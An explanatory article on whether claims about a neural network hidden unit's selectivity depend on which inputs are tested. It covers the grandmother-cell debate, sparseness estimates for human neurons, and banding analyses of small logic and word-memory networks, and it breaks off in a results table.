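# Testing a neural network's hidden units on every possible input in small artificial tasks

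## Why a claim about a unit's selectivity depends on the inputs tested

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple elements called units. The input layer holds numbers that describe a case, such as the brightness of each dot in a picture or a row of zeros and ones. The output layer holds the answer, such as the category the case belongs to. The hidden units are between these two layers. A hidden unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Many networks use the sigmoid function, which maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. During training, a learning procedure runs through many examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors at the output.

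Nobody decides in advance what a hidden unit will respond to. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes hidden-unit activations as an internal representation that recodes the input, changing which input patterns resemble each other. One example is exclusive-or, where the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Adding a single feature that detects when both inputs are on changes the similarities among the four patterns so that the network can solve the problem.

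Researchers usually study what a hidden unit represents the way neuroscientists study brain cells, by presenting inputs one at a time and recording the response. The conclusions they can draw depend on which inputs they present. They can present only a sample of all possible photographs, so some researchers train networks on small artificial tasks where they can test every possible input.

Researchers who record a unit's activity most often ask whether its code is local or distributed. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, defined a local representation as one that uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities. The same unit can count as either, depending on which entities one considers. For example, a reading model from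 1981 has one unit for each letter in each position and, above these, one unit for each word. The unit for an initial T is local with respect to letters but part of a distributed code with respect to words, because it becomes active for both "time" and "tame".

With a local code in this strict sense, an observer could tell from one unit's activation alone whether the category is present. Neuroscientists call such a unit in a brain a grandmother cell, after an imaginary neuron that fires only when you see your grandmother. In *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, Bowers (2017) describes the hypothesis more carefully, as the claim that a person identifies a familiar word, object or face when a single neuron fires beyond some threshold. Most psychologists and neuroscientists reject it, but Bowers takes it seriously and points out that artificial networks often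 learn units of this kind.

### The selectivity score

Suppose that a hidden unit is a candidate detector for a category A. The unit is selective for A if its activations for members of A do not overlap its activations for anything else. The selectivity score is the width of the gap between the two groups:

score = (lowest activation inside A) − (highest activation outside A)

A threshold set inside the gap can detect A without error if the score is positive, but no threshold can if the score is zero or negative. Some units signal a category by switching off, so their score is the lowest activation outside A minus the highest inside it.

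*When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (Gale, Martin and Bowers, 2018) covers both cases with one signed formula, which takes the smaller of two differences, Min[A] − Max[not-A] and Max[A] − Min[not-A]. The unit switches on for A if both differences are positive and off if both are negative. If the signs differ, the groups overlap. As printed, the formula gives the width of the gap for an "off" unit only if "smaller" means smaller in absolute size. That reading fits the paper's two example units, one scoring about +0.12 and the other, an "off" unit, about −0.2.

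A unit with three binary inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Let the category A be "the first input is on". Give the unit weights of 4, 5 and 5 on its three inputs, a bias of −6, and a sigmoid curve. There are eight possible inputs:

| Input pattern | In A? | Weighted sum | Activation | In the test sample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | −6 | 0.00 | yes |
| 001 | no | −1 | 0.27 | yes |
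| 010 | no | −1 | 0.27 | yes |
| 011 | no | 4 | 0.98 | no |
| 100 | yes | −2 | 0.12 | no |
| 101 | yes | 3 | 0.95 | yes |
| 110 | yes | 3 | 0.95 | yes |
| 111 | yes | 8 | 1.00 | yes |

The unit's score is +0.68 over the six patterns in the sample but −0.86 over all eight. In the sample, the lowest activation inside category A is 0.95 and the highest outside it is 0.27, so a researcher who tested only those six patterns would naturally report that the unit responds only when the first input is on. The two untested patterns contradict that report. The pattern 011 is outside A but produces 0.98, more than 101 or 110 does. The pattern 100 is in A but produces only 0.12, less than three of the four patterns outside A do. The score over all eight patterns is therefore 0.12 − 0.98.

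The weights show that this unit roughly detects whether at least two of the three inputs are on. In all six sampled patterns, the first input agrees with the majority, so the recordings fit this description and the mistaken one equally well. Testing either of the two missing patterns would have exposed the error. Adding only 011 lowers the score to −0.03, and adding only 100 lowers it to −0.15.

The claim that a unit responds only to A covers every input outside A, so proving it requires testing all of those inputs, while a single counterexample refutes it. The selectivity score is the gap between the unit's lowest activation on inputs in A and its highest activation on inputs outside A. Testing another input can only lower the first value, raise the second, or leave both unchanged, so the gap measured on some of the inputs is at least as large as the gap on all of them.

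### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

The best-known dispute over untested inputs concerns a brain cell. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight patients with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the origin of their seizures. The electrodes also picked up individual neurons in the medial temporal lobe, the region around the hippocampus that is important for memory. One neuron in the left hippocampus responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, firing almost five spikes on average between 300 and 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared. It responded very weakly or not at all to other faces, landmarks, animals and objects, and to pictures of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt.

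The patient saw 87 pictures in that session, and some threshold separated all seven Aniston pictures from the other 80. A positive selectivity score indicates the same lack of overlap.

Many of the 87 pictures showed the same people or objects. The team first held a morning screening session, which used about 94 images on average. These showed famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, along with images chosen after interviewing the patient. The team then selected whatever had drawn a response from at least one neuron and showed three to eight different views of each in a later testing session. An average testing session had 89 images of only 14 individuals or objects, plus some single views of other things.

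Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that the neuron coded only for Aniston. Of the 51 units they found that responded to an individual, building, animal or object across different views, eight responded to two different ones. They also wrote that in the time available they could explore only "a tiny portion of stimulus space". Their third reason for caution was that they had found an effective picture quickly. If a neuron responded to exactly one of 10,000 familiar things, a random hundred of those things would have only a 1% chance of including the right one. Finding it so easily suggests that the neuron would also have responded to pictures of other things. The team recorded dozens of neurons at a time and chose pictures likely to succeed, which weakens this argument but doesn't overturn it.

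According to Gale and colleagues, critics of grandmother cells often object that no matter how consistently a cell fires to one class, nobody can know whether it would also have fired to an untested stimulus.

### How many other things might drive such a neuron

In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) tried to estimate sparseness, the fraction of all stimuli, including those never shown, to which a neuron responds. The group included several of the people behind the Aniston recordings. They treated each response as all or nothing and assumed that the stimuli were independent and that all the neurons shared one sparseness. For each candidate value of sparseness, they calculated the probability of the observed number of pictures that drew a response, then used Bayes' rule to turn those probabilities into a distribution over sparseness.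 They did this for 34 sessions with 1,425 recorded units and averaged the results.

The mean was 0.54%. The group used an estimate from earlier work on vision that an adult recognises about 10,000 to 30,000 distinct objects. Multiplying that estimate by the mean gives roughly 50 to 150 objects per neuron.

This figure is an average over the recorded neurons, not a separate measurement of the Aniston neuron, though Gale and colleagues later cite it as an estimate of how many other images would drive that cell. It also depends on the criterion for a response. The 0.54% required firing at least five standard deviations above the neuron's baseline. With three standard deviations, the mean rises to 1.2%, which by the same multiplication gives 120 to 360 things. Waydo and colleagues regarded their result as an upper bound for two reasons. Many neurons near an electrode never fire during a session,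 so they aren't counted, and the pictures showed things familiar to the patient, which probably draw more responses than unfamiliar ones.

The most serious problem was the assumption that all neurons respond to the same fraction of stimuli. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, fitted later recordings from the same brain region and found that a model with this assumption matched the data extremely badly. A model with two groups of neurons fitted the hippocampal data well, with about 7% of the cells responding to 2.6% of stimuli and the other 93% responding to about 0.1%.

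That changes the estimate for a cell like the Aniston neuron. If a person knows 10,000 to 30,000 things, a neuron in the busy 7% would respond to 260 to 780 of them, and one in the quiet majority to only 10 to 30. On these figures, a neuron that responded to exactly one of 100 random stimuli would have about a six in seven chance of belonging to the quiet group. So a very selective hippocampal neuron most likely responds to perhaps a few dozen things or fewer, which is well below the famous estimate of 50 to 150 but still more than one.

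Magyar and Collins reached their result by pooling hundreds of thousands of pairings of a neuron with a stimulus, so it describes a population of neurons. They point out that an experimenter would need thousands of conceptually distinct stimuli to establish the same thing for one neuron, and they say that a direct test of the one-concept idea is apparently impossible.

### The argument between Bowers and his critics

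In a 2009 article in *Psychological Review*, Bowers argued that recordings like these make grandmother cells biologically plausible. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, argued in reply that proving a neuron is specific to a single thing would require testing it on "all possible things". An experimenter who tests fewer can only estimate how sparse the neuron's responses are within the sample.

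They illustrated this with a 1992 study of monkeys, in which one of 850 neurons responded strongly to a single face in a set of 27 and weakly to one other. A defender of local codes would naturally say that the remaining 849 coded for faces outside the set. But the selective neuron might have responded to faces outside the set as well, so it is inconsistent to use untested faces to explain the silent neurons while ignoring them when describing the selective one.

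Two positive results are enough to show that a neuron responds to more than one thing, so testing a sample of inputs can rule out a local code. Sampling can never fully confirm a local code, because that would require a negative result for everything other than the one thing the neuron responds to.

Bowers had also suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli might all show the same person. Plaut and McClelland replied that a neuron that responds to one thing out of U has a sparseness of 1/U. The lowest plausible estimate of sparseness was 0.2%, so U could be at most 500, and people recognise far more than 500 things. Their argument is stronger, but Bowers's reading has some basis, because the method counted pictures as independent stimuli, whereas the 2005 testing sessions included several pictures of the same person.

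Bowers's main reply was that grandmother cell theory covers only familiar categories, and that no one ever proposed a dedicated neuron for an unfamiliar face. Bowers gave this answer in 2010 and repeats it in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*. The theory also allows a neuron to respond more weakly to similar things, as long as the neuron passes the threshold only for its own category. Bowers, Martin and Gale make the same point about familiarity against studies that used unfamiliar stimuli, in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*.

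The restriction seems fair, because a hypothesis about how people recognise their acquaintances does not depend on how they respond to strangers' faces. The restriction also makes "all possible things" a finite set whose size can be estimated. But that set still has 10,000 to 30,000 members, and the experimenters had shown about a hundred pictures. Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, preferred to replace the sharp categories with a single continuum that includes distributed, local and grandmother-cell codes, and proposed describing a code by its sparseness.

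### What a sample can rule out

A sample without a single exception does carry information, and a short calculation shows how much. Let p be the unknown fraction of stimuli outside the category that would drive the neuron. If an experimenter draws one stimulus at random, the chance of no response is 1 − p. For n independent draws, the chance of no response at all is (1 − p)^n. A large p makes such a run of silence improbable. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the probability of complete silence has fallen to 5%:

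(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had reported series of operations with no serious blood vessel injuries. In the published series the paper examined, zero injuries were compatible with a true rate from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on how many patients the surgeons had treated.

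For a neuron that stays silent through 100 random stimuli, the limit is 3/100, or 3%. This means that up to 300 of 10,000 familiar things could drive the neuron, or up to 900 of 30,000. The bound is much looser than the estimate of Waydo's group because it uses only one neuron's record. It is only an upper limit, and the true number may be zero.

Even 100 may overstate the number of independent tests, because seven views of one actress are not seven independent samples of the things a person knows. If we count only the 14 distinct individuals or objects in an average testing session, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 19%, so the neuron could respond to as many as about 1,900 to 5,800 other things. The screening session adds evidence if the electrode was still recording the same neuron a few hours later.

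The calculation assumes random sampling, in which every member of the population has the same chance of selection and each draw is independent of the others. The pictures used in 2005 were not sampled this way. The team chose celebrities and items from the patient's own life, then kept the ones that had worked. This could have raised the response rate, as Waydo's group suspected. Selection can also err in the other direction by leaving out a whole region of the population, and the bound then does not apply to that region.

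If a researcher tested the three-input unit on six of the eight patterns, chosen at random, the chance of missing both revealing patterns would be 1 in 28. But if the researcher's data source contained only patterns in which the first input agrees with the majority, the researcher would miss both, however many cases they collected.

Larger random samples tighten the limit on p, but they are a poor way to show that p is zero. Suppose that exactly one of 10,000 familiar things is an exception. A random sample without repeats must contain 9,500 of them to have a 95% chance of including the exception, and testing the other 500 as well would make finding it certain.

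A human patient cannot be tested on every possible input. The 2005 sessions took about half an hour to show some 89 pictures six times each. At that pace, 10,000 things would take 56 hours and 30,000 would take 169, while the recording conditions could change within a few hours. Later experiments have not come much closer. *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* reports recordings from 4,917 units, five times as many as in 2005, in 25 patients who were shown 100 images.

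### Where listing every input stops being feasible

An artificial network removes most of these obstacles. After training, its weights stay fixed, and the same input always produces the same activation. A computer can also present inputs without stopping. The remaining obstacle is the number of possible inputs. An input layer with n binary units has 2^n possible patterns, so each added unit doubles the work. The times below assume a computer that tests a million patterns per second.

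| Input layer | Number of possible inputs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 binary inputs | 2^10 = 1,024 | a thousandth of a second |
| 32 binary inputs | 2^32 = 4,294,967,296 | 72 minutes |
| 500 binary inputs | 2^500, about 3 × 10^150 | about 10^137 years |
| Colour photograph, 224 by 224 dots | about 10^362,507 | about 10^362,494 years |

The last row describes a common input format for image networks. Each of the 50,176 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value, making 150,528 numbers with 256 possible levels each. Nearly all of the possible pictures would look like television static.

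At a million patterns per second, testing every pattern is practical only up to somewhere between 40 and 50 binary inputs. A unit with 45 would take a little over a year. A machine a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more inputs in the same time, so better computers will not extend the method from 50 binary inputs to 500. For a larger network, testing "every input" has to mean something other than testing every pattern that the input layer could accept.

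### Three meanings of "every input"

Consider a network that adds two single digits. It has ten binary inputs for each digit, and turning on exactly one input in each group marks the digit. The 20 inputs can form 2^20 = 1,048,576 patterns, which make up the input space. Most of these patterns don't represent a sum, because at least one group has no digit marked or more than one. The rules of the task allow only 10 × 10 = 100 patterns, which make up the task domain. If the researcher generated only 80 of the 100 pairs for training and testing, those 80 are the dataset.

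A test is exhaustive when it presents every member of a stated set, which here could be the 80 pairs in the dataset, all 100 pairs of digits, or every possible input pattern. Suppose a hidden unit seems to respond only when the first digit is 7. The researcher can check this with certainty for the dataset, without the 3/n limit, because the 80 recordings cover every pair in it. But if the unit has a single exception among the 100 pairs, and the researcher chose the 80 at random, there is a 20% chance that the exception is among the 20 pairs left out. If the researcher tests all 100 pairs and finds no exception, the claim holds for addition. The unit may still respond strongly to some pattern in which no 7 appears and four other inputs are on at once. That response would refute the claim that the unit responds only to a 7 in the first place, whatever the input, but not the same claim limited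 to addition.

A dataset may contain only a tiny fraction of the inputs a task allows. Suppose a task allows 10^30 inputs, and a researcher draws 1,000 at random from those outside the category. If none of them activates the unit, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of exceptions. There could still be as many as 3 × 10^27 exceptions, even though the researcher has tested every input in the dataset.

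The argument over grandmother cells involves the same three sets of inputs. The pictures on the laptop were the dataset, Bowers's familiar categories are the task domain, and Plaut and McClelland's "all possible things" is closer to the input space. Both sides could agree about every recording and still disagree about whether the neuron was selective, because they were judging selectivity over different sets of inputs.

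Even when a network's dataset is small, experimenters must choose which inputs to test. Gale and colleagues used codewords of 500 binary digits, drawn from 2^500 possible codewords. They counted a unit as selective only if it was selective over all the data that the network could reasonably be expected to tell apart, and they left it to experimenters and reviewers to decide what was reasonable.

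## 1986 to 1998: recording every training pattern in small logic networks

The 1986 papers that made backpropagation widely known tested it on tasks with very few inputs. This training procedure works backwards from the errors at the output to find how each weight should change. With so few inputs, the researchers could say exactly what some of the hidden units did.

Exclusive-or has four input patterns, and these make up its dataset, its task domain and its input space. In one network that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained on it, the only hidden unit came on when both inputs were off, which turned the output off. Recording the network's activations on each of the four patterns is enough to confirm this.

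Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, also trained a network with two hidden units to detect whether a row of six binary digits is symmetrical, using all 64 possible rows. Within each hidden unit, the weights on mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical row produced a sum of zero and a negative bias kept both units off. The three weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, so no asymmetrical row produced a sum of zero, and every such row turned on one of the two units. Reversing a row changes the sign of the sum, so each unit came on for 28 of the 56 asymmetrical rows. Each unit was also off for the other 28, so neither was selective for symmetry, but both were off only for the eight symmetrical rows.

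*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. The network received a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", and had to name whoever had that relationship to the person. Hinton trained it on 100 of the 104 possible questions. It answered all four of the remaining questions correctly in one run and three of them in another.

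Six hidden units received input only from the 24 units that stood for people. Hinton interpreted them from their weights. One mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. Only one of the 24 person inputs is on at a time, so each weight, together with the bias, determines the hidden unit's response to one person. Reading the 24 weights is therefore the same as testing the unit on all 24 people. This is not true when many inputs are on at once in varying combinations.

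### The 576 logic problems

Few researchers expected to understand larger networks this way. Two of them wrote in 1989 that all you can see inside a network is "a big pile of goo" (quoted in Dawson and Medler, 1996, *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning*). Michael Dawson's group at the University of Alberta wanted to show that the inside of a network could be understood. In *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands* (1995), Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues trained a network on logic problems and recorded how every hidden unit responded to every problem in the training set.

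The problems came from a 1991 book by Bechtel and Abrahamsen. Each has two premises and a conclusion, and the network had to identify the type of argument and whether it was valid. There were six valid forms:

| Form | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | If A then B | A | B |
| Modus tollens | If A then C | Not C | Not A |
| Alternative syllogism, type 1 | D or A | Not D | A |
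| Alternative syllogism, type 2 | B or C | Not C | B |
| Disjunctive syllogism, type 1 | Not both C and D | C | Not D |
| Disjunctive syllogism, type 2 | Not both A and D | D | Not A |

The letters could be any of four variables or their negations. There are 12 ways to choose two different letters in order, and four ways to negate one, both or neither, so each form has 48 versions. The six valid forms make 288 of the 576 problems in the set, which leaves 288 for invalid arguments.

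The network had 14 binary inputs, ten hidden units and three outputs. Two of the inputs encoded the connective (if...then, or, not both...and). The other 12 allow three inputs for each of the four places a letter can occupy, just enough to specify one of four letters and whether it is negated.

The hidden units were "value units", which replace the sigmoid with a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, function. A value unit is most active at one particular weighted sum of its inputs, and its activation falls towards zero on both sides, whereas a sigmoid unit's activation keeps rising as the sum rises.

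### From activations to features

Once the network had learned the task, the researchers froze its weights, presented all 576 problems again and recorded each hidden unit's activation. They then drew a jitter plot for each unit, with one dot per problem. Later researchers drew the same kind of plot for networks trained on words and photographs.

The dots for a value unit often formed separate vertical stripes, which the group called bands. The next step was to mark where each band began and ended. *Banding Analysis*, a guide to software for this method, describes choosing the bands by hand, so the method involves some judgement. The method also depends on the type of unit, since according to Dawson and Medler, the 1995 study did not find banding to be typical of standard networks with sigmoid units.

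Finally, the group looked for what the inputs in each band had in common, which they called definite features. A unary definite feature is an input digit that has the same value throughout the band. A binary definite feature is a pair of digits that are always equal or always opposite. If a band contained only the patterns 1001, 1010 and 1110, its unary feature would be that the first digit is 1, and its binary feature would be that the third and fourth digits are opposite. The researchers could interpret almost all the bands in the logic network using these features.

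The clearest case was hidden unit 8, which had three bands of 192 problems each. The details are given by Berkeley, in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, a paper presented in 1997 and published in 2000:

| Band | Problems | Mean activation | Connective code | Connective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 | 0.03 | 01 | or |
| B | 192 | 0.11 | 11 | if...then |
| C | 192 | 0.82 | 10 | not both...and |

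Each band contained all the problems with one connective and no others. If we use the band averages as rough stand-ins for the individual activations, the selectivity score is about 0.82 − 0.11 = 0.71 for "not both" and about 0.08 for "or", for which the unit switches off. "If...then" has a negative score in both directions because its band is between the other two, but a pair of thresholds would still pick it out because its activations don't overlap with theirs. A jitter plot can therefore show a clean separation that the selectivity score misses.

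In *Connectionism Reconsidered*, Berkeley notes that researchers could have predicted some sensitivity to the connective without looking inside the network, because the validity of these arguments depends on the connective. They could not have predicted from this that a single unit would separate all three connectives. Berkeley also says that unit 8 was not typical.

Hidden unit 3 was harder to describe. Of the 576 problems, 456 fell into a band with a median activation of zero and no definite features. The group often found such bands near zero, and concluded that they held whatever the unit's other bands were not sensitive to. Another 12 problems formed a band at 0.81. All of them used "or" and had a negated first letter, among other shared properties. The third band, at 0.99, had 86 problems and two definite features: the first letter of the first premise matched the letter in the conclusion,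 and the second matched the letter in the second premise. (The printed counts add up to 554, so 22 problems are missing from the table.)

Unit 3 does not simply detect those two matches, because at least 24 problems that have both must be in the band at zero. The 12 problems in the 0.81 band have both matches, and so do all the problems of modus tollens and the second type of each syllogism. Those types would come to 144 problems if the set included every version. Even if all 22 missing problems were of those types, 122 would remain, and the two active bands together hold only 98. A definite feature is one that every input in a band shares, but inputs outside the band may share it too. For unit 8, the counts rule out any such inputs outside the band.

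### A rule with one condition missing

Berkeley and colleagues also looked at combinations of bands across the whole hidden layer. For every valid modus ponens problem, units 2, 7 and 8 were in band B and the other seven were in band A. When the researchers combined these bands' definite features, they got something very close to the rule in logic textbooks.

| Condition for a valid modus ponens | Textbook rule | Network's rule |
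|---|---|---|
| The connective is "if...then" | yes | yes |
| The second premise has the same letter as the "if" part | yes | yes |
| The conclusion has the same letter as the "then" part | yes | yes |
| The second premise and the "if" part are both negated or both not | yes | yes |
| The conclusion and the "then" part are both negated or both not | yes | no |

Berkeley attributes the missing condition to the restricted training set. The network could do without that condition only if none of the 576 problems required it. The argument "If A then B. A. Therefore not B." is invalid, but it meets all four of the network's conditions. It differs from a valid modus ponens only in the sign of the conclusion, which a single input digit would encode. There are 48 arguments like this, one for each version of modus ponens.

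If the four conditions determine the network's answer, it would classify all 48 as valid. Berkeley reports no test of them, though a researcher could check by running the network on these 48 inputs. The recordings from the training set can't show whether the rule holds for new problems, because the researchers derived it from features they found by comparing the 576 problems with one another, and a new problem might fall outside the bands.

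This example also weakens the suggestion in *Connectionism Reconsidered* that the traditional rules of inference might be the only successful way to determine validity. A network could apparently solve these 576 problems with a rule that would also accept some invalid arguments.

### Inputs outside the training set

Fourteen binary inputs allow 2^14 = 16,384 patterns, and the researchers recorded the network's response to 576 of them, or 3.5%. A quarter of the patterns, 4,096, have the connective code 00, which the training set never used. The other 12,288, more than 20 times the number in the training set, have a legitimate connective. Many of these are odd arguments such as "If A then A. B. Therefore C."

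To predict how unit 8 would respond to the unused code, 00, suppose that the other 12 inputs have little effect on the unit, as its bands suggest. The sum for 00 must then equal the sum for 10 plus the sum for 01 minus the sum for 11, because the two connective weights cancel and leave only the bias. But we can't recover these sums from the unit's activations alone, because a bell curve reaches each height twice, once on each side of its peak.

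Let x be the distance of the sum from the peak, scaled so that the activation is e^(−x²). The average activations for 10, 01 and 11 were 0.82, 0.03 and 0.11, which correspond to x = ±0.45, ±1.87 and ±1.49. Trying every combination of signs gives four possible distances for 00:

| Distance from the peak for code 00 | Activation |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | about 1.0 |
| 0.83 | about 0.5 |
| 2.91 | about 0.0002 |
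| 3.80 | practically 0 |

So, given its average activations for the three known codes, the unit could be fully on, half on or off for the fourth. If it were fully on, "detects when the second connective digit is off" would describe it more accurately than "detects 'not both'". The distinction doesn't matter within the logic task. The unit's weights, or one more recording, would show how it responds to the fourth code.

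Dawson and Medler applied the same method to a much larger dataset of 8,124 mushroom descriptions, training a network to tell edible mushrooms from inedible ones. Each description gave 21 features of a hypothetical mushroom from one of 23 kinds. The network had only four hidden units and classified every example correctly after 108 passes through the data. They then "wiretapped" each hidden unit, recording its activity for all 8,124 patterns.

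Three of the units mostly detected signs of poison, and 4,064 of the 4,208 edible mushrooms left all four units in their lowest band. The network classified these as edible because it detected no signs of poison. The other 144 edible mushrooms formed three groups of 48, each with its own combination of bands.

This procedure was safe for the 8,124 examples because the researchers had checked them all. It would be dangerous for a new poisonous species with features the network had never needed to detect, since that mushroom could leave every hidden unit inactive and be classified as edible. Value units make this more likely because their activation is near zero when the sum is far from the peak in either direction.

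### Whether the bands are symbols

Berkeley used the logic network to challenge an influential distinction between conventional programs and neural networks, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had drawn in 1988. A conventional program might represent a concept with one symbol and retrieve it in one step. Smolensky argued that neural networks operate below the level of symbols, with many units sharing that work. In his account, each unit's activity is a "subsymbol", and the network combines these activities by arithmetic.

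The activations of unit 8 are subsymbols in this sense, but each one also denotes a particular connective. Berkeley pointed out that this makes them symbols under Vera and Simon's broad definition, which requires only that a pattern can designate something. They don't meet Touretzky and Pomerleau's stricter definition, which also requires that symbols can combine into larger structures. Berkeley left the choice of definition open, but thought the logic network provided suggestive evidence that neural networks are symbolic systems.

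Dawson had some sympathy with this. Dawson, Medler and Berkeley (1997) had argued in *PDP networks can provide models that are not mere implementations* that the inside of a network can look very much like a classical symbolic theory. But in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, Piercey and Dawson (1999) thought Berkeley had gone too far by considering only what the bands stood for and ignoring how the network used them.

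They made their case with a larger version of Hinton's family trees, which had six families of the same shape and 52 answerable questions about each. They trained a network with 21 inputs, six hidden units and nine outputs on all 312 questions, and recorded the hidden units' activations for each one. The training set therefore covered the whole task domain, though the input layer could accept 2^21 (about two million) patterns.

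Two of the hidden units identified the family. Unit 0 had six bands of 52 questions, one for each family. Unit 4 had separate bands for families 1, 5 and 6, and grouped the other three together. The remaining four units did not distinguish between families and responded to broad groups of questions. One of them separated questions with male answers from those with female answers.

The network identified a person by combining these broad groups. Piercey and Dawson give the example of asking for the father of a certain woman in the second generation. One unit's band covered questions about either her mother or her father, and another's covered all 156 questions with a male answer. Only her father fits both descriptions, so these two bands are enough to identify him. The other two units also fell into bands consistent with him. When the question was about her mother, only the unit for the sex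 of the answer moved to a different band.

Piercey and Dawson call this coarse coding, in which each unit responds to a broad range of things and the overlap between units identifies one of them. Wiles and Ollila's *Intersecting regions* (1992) had described something similar in networks that represented conjunctions of features in a visual scene as overlapping regions of hidden-unit activity.

The argument is more surprising for the two family units, because an observer can read the family directly from unit 0. Piercey and Dawson say that the network still needs both units. If someone removed unit 0 and asked about family 5, unit 4 would fall into its "family 5" band, but the output would be wrong. They don't report running this test.

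The output code shows why one easily interpreted unit may not be enough. Three output units represent the family's number in binary, and the second digit must be on for families 2, 3 and 6. If the bands of unit 0 run from low to high activation in alphabetical order, as they do in the logic network, those families occupy the first, third and fifth bands. The output unit for that digit would then have to alternate between on and off as the activation of unit 0 increased. A value unit has only one peak, so it can't do this using unit 0 alone and must also use information from unit 4.

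A researcher could correctly conclude from the jitter plot for unit 0 alone that the unit's activation identifies the family for every question in the task, which is enough to make it a local code. Piercey and Dawson are right that this does not imply that the rest of the network can use the unit by itself. But their argument does not refute Berkeley's broader definition of a symbol, which requires only that the activation stand for something.

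Dawson and Piercey later backed up their argument with lesioning studies. Berkeley repeated these and found that the effects depended on the threshold function they had chosen. With a function much closer to the one in the original studies, the significant effects disappeared.

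## 2014 to 2017: hidden units tested on all 1,000 possible words

Berkeley and colleagues recorded their logic network's hidden units only on the problems used in training. Starting in 2014, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues at the University of Bristol drew the same kind of jitter plot for networks trained to remember short lists of made-up words. In their second study, the task's rules allowed exactly 1,000 words. They recorded every hidden unit on all 1,000, including at least 700 that were not used in training.

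The group wanted to explain why some brain cells respond so selectively. They thought selective codes help a network or brain hold several things in memory at once.

### Why overlapping patterns get confused

A distributed code works well for one item at a time. If the same units hold two items at once, the items' activity patterns merge, and another pair of items might have produced the same merged pattern. Researchers call this the superposition catastrophe.

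Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, repeats an example that Frank Rosenblatt, an early neural network researcher, gave in 1961. One unit comes on for a triangle, another for a square, a third for any shape in the upper half of the picture, and a fourth for any shape in the lower half. A single triangle at the top turns on two units, which clearly identify the shape and its position. When a triangle and a square appear together, one in each half, all four units come on, and nobody can tell from them which shape is at the top.

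The same thing can happen with words. Here are two ways to represent four words with four units:

| Word | Distributed code | Local code |
|---|---|---|
| ban | 1100 | 1000 |
| bop | 0011 | 0100 |
| cis | 1010 | 0010 |
| dux | 0101 | 0001 |

In the distributed code, "ban" and "bop" together turn on all four units, and so do "cis" and "dux". The local code distinguishes the two pairs, giving 1100 for the first and 0011 for the second, but it needs a unit for every word.

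In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) tested whether this ambiguity pushes a network towards local codes. They used a recurrent network, whose hidden units also receive their layer's activations from the previous step, so it can hold earlier words while taking in later ones. The network received a list one word at a time, then had to turn on an output unit for each word in the list, in any order. Each network trained on lists of a single length, either one, three, five or seven words. The group called a unit local if its selectivity score was above 0.5 in either direction.

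In networks with 200 hidden units and a vocabulary of 30 words, many units responded to only one word. *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models to better understand* (Bowers, 2017) shows one that responded only to "cot". According to Martin, the networks with the longest lists and the most overlapping inputs had a dedicated unit for 21 of the 30 words on average. With 300 words, there were more words than hidden units, and the group found no word units. They did find letter units, an average of six with lists of three words and 28 with lists of five or seven, but none in networks trained on single words.

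The number of local codes rose with the number of words the network had to hold. Even with these codes, the networks got only about 20% right with seven words from the large vocabulary.

These networks had one output unit for each word in the vocabulary, so no other word had a correct answer. For tests of single words, the vocabulary was therefore both the dataset and the task domain.

### A task with exactly 1,000 words

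The next study changed the output so that the network could produce words it had never seen. In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (2015), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues built every word from an opening consonant (the onset), a vowel and a closing consonant (the coda). There were ten of each, which gave 1,000 possible words. The paper calls all 30 parts letters, although some of the vowels, such as "ea", have two. Each letter had its own input unit and its own output unit, and one extra input unit and one extra output unit marked the end of a list. The network had 200 hidden units with sigmoid activation functions.

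This time the network had to recall the words in order. The group trained it on either 30 or 300 of the 1,000 words, chosen so that every letter appeared about equally often. The network saw either single words or lists that grew one word at a time from one to nine, then started again at one. List training continued until the network could recall six trained words about half the time, roughly as often as people can.

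| Training | Vocabulary | Training trials | Recall of untrained words | Units scoring above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 30 | 1 million | 81% | none |
| Single words | 300 | 1 million | 100% | none |
| Lists of one to nine | 30 | 3 million | very poor | none |
| Lists of one to nine | 300 | 15 million | almost as good as for trained words | 33 |

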